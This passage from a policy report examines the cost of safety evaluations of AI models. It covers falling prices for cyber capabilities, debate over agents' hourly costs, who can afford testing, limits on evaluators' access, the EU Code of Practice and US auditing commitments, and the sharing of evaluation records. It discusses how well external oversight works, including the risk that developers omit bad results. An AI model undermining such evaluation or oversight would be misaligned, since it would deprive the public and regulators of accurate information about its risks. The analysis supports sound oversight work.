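The next table assumes that an ability becomes widely affordable at $10 per attempt. Its two starting costs are $168, the median for GPT-6.2 Astra's successful attempts on the Zero Energy cyber range, and $2,600, for the MirrorCode attempt.

| Yearly fall in price | Where the figure comes from | From $168 to $10 | From $2,600 to $10 |
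|---|---|---|---|
| 4.7-fold | Gundlach and colleagues, software faults | 22 months | 43 months |
| 9-fold | Cottier, lowest | 15 months | 30 months |
| 31-fold | Gundlach and colleagues, highest science scores | 10 months | 19 months |
| 900-fold | Cottier, highest | 5 months | 10 months |

Cottier warns that prices may not keep falling this fast. The highest figure is also a poor estimate for agents. Gundlach and colleagues got lower estimates partly because they measured the cost of full benchmark runs rather than the price per token, which accounts for newer models using more tokens.

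Early warning is worth paying for only if somebody can use the time, for example to fix vulnerable software. Otherwise, waiting a year is better value. The table understates the case for paying early to test for dangerous abilities, because a well-funded attacker does not need to wait for the price to fall to $10.

Spending more on testing today's model does not always reveal what the next one will do. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol's results did not indicate that its successors would succeed on Zero Energy. Cheap tests can also miss abilities, as the results with low token limits showed. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) quotes AISI's warning that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive".

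Cottier estimates that thorough and timely testing would cost "perhaps on the order of millions of dollars per year". Figures from earlier sections make this plausible. For one model, a tester might buy:

- five attempts at each of AISI's 71 narrow cyber tasks, for $3,550
- ten attempts at Zero Energy, for $1,680
- 3,000 agent attempts to rule out a behaviour that occurs once in 1,000, for $3,390
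- the 90 attempts of the MirrorCode leaderboard, for $22,600 to $234,000

The total is between $31,000 and $243,000 per model, or $0.3 to $2.4 million for ten models a year. Almost all of the difference comes from the longest software tasks.

### Are agents getting dearer per hour of work?

Longer tasks cost more, but they also replace more human work. In December 2025 the philosopher Ord, in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, asked whether the cost of an agent is rising even relative to the work it does. Ord defined an hourly cost:

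Hourly cost = cost of a task at the model's 50% time horizon / length of that task in human hours

Ord used a METR chart of how each model's time horizon grows with the money available per task. On each curve, Ord marked a "sweet spot", where the hourly cost is lowest, and a saturation point, where 10% more money lengthens the time horizon by only 1%. Ord could not use METR's total spending to answer the question, because METR lets agents run until their scores stop rising, and sometimes far longer.

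At the task lengths where they are most cost-effective, models cost between $0.40 an hour (Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) and $40 an hour (o3), compared with $120 for a human engineer. Near the longest tasks they can complete, Grok 4's cost rose to $13 an hour and o3's to $350. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, so the cost per task rose from about $10 to $240 while the task length less than tripled.

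Models with longer time horizons also tended to have higher hourly costs. Ord considers this moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising exponentially and that practical use will fall further behind METR's trend. But the sample was small, and METR had estimated the costs of some OpenAI models from those of o1, an expensive older model. Ord suspects those models' true costs were several times lower than estimated.

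In METR's records of individual attempts, however, successful attempts by recent models cost roughly 3% of what a human would on tasks close to each model's 50% time horizon. This share has not risen as time horizons have grown. Counting failed attempts raises the cost for some reasoning models but does not produce an upward trend. Progress also looks almost as fast under a tight budget, with the time horizon doubling every 3.0 to 3.3 months whether spending per task was uncapped or capped at one thirty-second of the human cost.

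The disagreement is mostly about which cost to divide by the length of the task. Ord uses the budget per task that a model needs to reach a given time horizon. The 3% figure is based on what successful attempts spent. GPT-5, for example, spent a median of $1.29 when it succeeded on tasks of one to two hours, but it needed a budget of more than $10 per task to reach a time horizon in that range. The budget has to cover much longer tasks, because successes on those help raise the time horizon. Dividing that budget by the shorter time horizon overstates the cost of an hour's work, by a factor of 9 to 64 for the models compared.

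Actual spending is the better measure for someone deciding whether to use an agent instead of an employee. It is still approximate, because METR's records do not separate input from output tokens, and agents may succeed mainly on the cheaper tasks of a given length. Ord's budget is closer to what a tester must be prepared to spend, because testers also pay for failed attempts and must set the limit high enough for the hardest tasks.

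Testing the newest models becomes more expensive on either view. At 3% of a human rate of $120 an hour, an agent costs $3.60 per hour of human work. That comes to $7 for a two-hour task, $72 for a 20-hour task and $1,440 for a 400-hour task. If the percentage stays constant while time horizons double about every three months, the cost of an attempt at the limit of a model's ability rises more than tenfold a year. The $251 MirrorCode attempt fits this pattern. An engineer would need 2 to 17 weeks for the same job, which would cost about $9,600 to $82,000 at $120 an hour, so the agent cost 0.3% to 2.6% as much.

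### Who can afford it

Developers can absorb these costs most easily. For a model that cost $50 million to train, the $243,000 set of tests above would add about 0.5% to that cost. Developers also run their own models at cost, without paying the margin in the list price.

Some government institutes can also afford them. The UK's AI Security Institute has £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff, and over £15 million to give in grants. At $1.30 to the pound, the $2.4 million upper estimate for ten models would be just under 3% of its annual funding. The UK government set up the institute to provide publicly accountable evaluations. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, which uses the institute's original name, argues that developers' own safety research follows no common standard, and that only governments can run tests that depend on secret national security knowledge.

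AISI also has priority access to public computing power worth more than £1.5 billion. Part of this is the *AI Research Resource* (2026), which gives researchers and companies time on two supercomputers, Isambard-AI in Bristol and Dawn in Cambridge. Such machines can host open-weight models and supply GPUs for sandboxes, which protects AISI from rising cloud rental prices. But most leading models are closed, so AISI still needs tokens from their developers to test them.

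Nonprofits depend on donors and on developers' help, such as the free tokens that METR uses.

University groups are the least able to pay for these tests. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* notes that one pass of GAIA, the set of research questions, can cost more than a doctoral student's yearly travel budget. Running PaperBench three times on each of six models would cost over $150,000. OpenAI made a cheaper version of PaperBench because many groups could not afford the original. It costs about $4,200 per pass instead of $9,500, but it never runs the agent's code, so it cannot test whether the reproduced experiments work.

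The same article lists government safety institutes among those limited by money before technical skill. This is hard to believe of AISI, but it may well be true of smaller institutes.

### Access that money cannot buy

In July 2026, testers said in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* that larger tests used ever more computing power, and that some developers now gave them days with a new model instead of weeks. Several testers often had to share one connection to the model, with a cap on how fast they could use it.

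A cap like this can matter more than the price. Five attempts at each of the 71 cyber tasks use about 9 billion tokens, if $10 buys 25 million. With a hypothetical cap of one million tokens per minute, the test takes just over six days, or more than twelve if another tester uses half of the allowance. A tester who has the model for five days could not finish in either case, even with more money.

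Some benchmarks are also expensive for reasons other than computing. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, told Axios that a client wanted a harder cyber benchmark built on serious, unpublished software flaws. Information about one such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, so ten would cost $500,000 to $1 million, far more than running the AI models' attempts at the benchmark.

Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, said testing periods were short and access was limited because the arrangement was voluntary. Developers choose whom to let in, so testers "have to stay on their good side".

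Refusing free tokens from a developer makes a tester only slightly more independent. If METR's roughly 1,000 attempts cost between $1 and $10 each, the tokens for one model are worth $1,000 to $10,000, which a donor could cover quite easily. But only the developer can provide access to an unreleased model, so a tester would depend on it even after paying for every token. The main exception is very long tasks, where the free tokens could be worth hundreds of thousands of dollars per model.

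A developer that gives a tester free tokens still has some influence over the tester, because it could provide fewer after an unwelcome report. It would help if both sides agreed on the amount before testing began and the tester published it with the results.

### What the rules require

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (general-purpose AI, 2025) has the most detailed rules on resources. Independent experts wrote the Code as a voluntary way for developers to comply with the EU's AI Act, according to the Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

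Developers who sign the Code must give the teams that test the riskiest kinds of model "adequate compute budgets", including enough for long, parallel and repeated attempts. They must also provide enough staff and engineering support to find software faults and refusals that lower the scores. The Code suggests allowing at least 20 business days for most tests. Developers must give outside evaluators adequate access, information, time and other resources on the same terms. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) likewise lists compute budgets among the things developers should give outside evaluators.

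After release, developers must give a suitable number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model and to the version with the fewest safeguards. Developers may not train on the test data without permission or retaliate against evaluators who follow the Code's conditions. They normally cannot delay publication by more than 30 business days.

These duties address most of the complaints that Axios reported, but the Code doesn't define "adequate" or specify a sum of money, number of tokens or usage rate. The closest it comes to a minimum is requiring testers to elicit at least as much capability from the model as likely misusers could. On that reading, a budget of $10 per attempt would be inadequate if attackers could plausibly spend $168.

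The Code also exempts a developer from outside evaluation if it can show that its model is similar to, or safer than, one it has already assessed. A developer is also exempt if it searches early and finds no qualified evaluator, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty. The developer must describe the resources it gave to testers in a report to the Commission's AI Office, which the public might not see in full.

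The AI Office can enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose AI models from August 2026 for new models and August 2027 for existing ones, according to *European Commission receives final version of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), from Malta's data protection authority (IDPC). There has therefore been little time to learn what the office will accept as adequate.

American commitments are voluntary and much less specific about resources. In September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord with President Trump. Duball describes it as self-regulation in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. On December 3 the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the year, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The auditors have no deadline for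 finishing, as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

The published deadlines do not specify who pays for the auditors' computing power or how much they get. A company that hires an auditor normally pays the fee, but the fee may not cover tokens. The auditors may not need many tokens, though. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the auditors' task under the accord is to assess whether a company's internal controls work. An auditor could do much of that by reading documents and interviewing staff, without testing the model.

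The US government also reviews some models before release. Developers can volunteer a model for up to 30 days of review, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026). That is about as long as the EU's 20 business days. The programme appears to leave out open-weight models, whose testers are the most affected by the price of renting chips.

### Paying once for the same test

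Testers could save money by sharing detailed results. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* describes how a developer, a university group, an auditor and a journalist may each pay to run the same model on the same benchmark. Most of them publish only a score, so the next group cannot build on the work.

If four groups each paid $9,500 to run PaperBench once, they would spend $38,000 in total. If one group ran it and published the full records, and the other three each repeated a tenth of it as a check, the total would be $12,350, or 68% less. Research on algorithms that design neural networks offers a precedent. NAS-Bench-101 used more than 100 years of processor time to train networks and published the results as a table, so other researchers could look up a result instead of using sometimes 100 GPU-hours or more on each comparison.

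Every Eval Ever, the shared collection mentioned earlier, applies this idea to AI evaluations. It provides a common format and programs that convert records from widely used testing software, including AISI's Inspect. Dozens of contributors have added results. The coalition that runs the collection also wrote the article, where it argues that using each expensive result twice would save more than all the methods for shrinking benchmarks combined. That seems too strong for agent tests, where using a result twice halves the cost and keeping only medium-difficulty tasks saves about as much.

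Researchers have already benefited from shared records. Studies by Ndzomga and by Srinivasan and Menzies used results from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard that had cost more than $40,000 to produce. Gundlach and colleagues relied on Epoch AI's token counts.

Safety tests are harder to share than ordinary benchmarks. If METR published full records of its private tasks, developers could train on them, and later scores would mean less. Records of successful cyberattacks could help attackers. Testers can still publish scores, token counts and failure rates, which help others plan a budget but not check the result. Archived results also apply only to the model version and scaffold that were tested.

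Public archives cannot help with a model that nobody outside the company has used. The developer could give outside testers its own records before release, so the testers could spend a short testing period on spot checks and new tasks instead of repeating the standard ones. But they would have to trust that the developer had included its bad results as well as its good ones.
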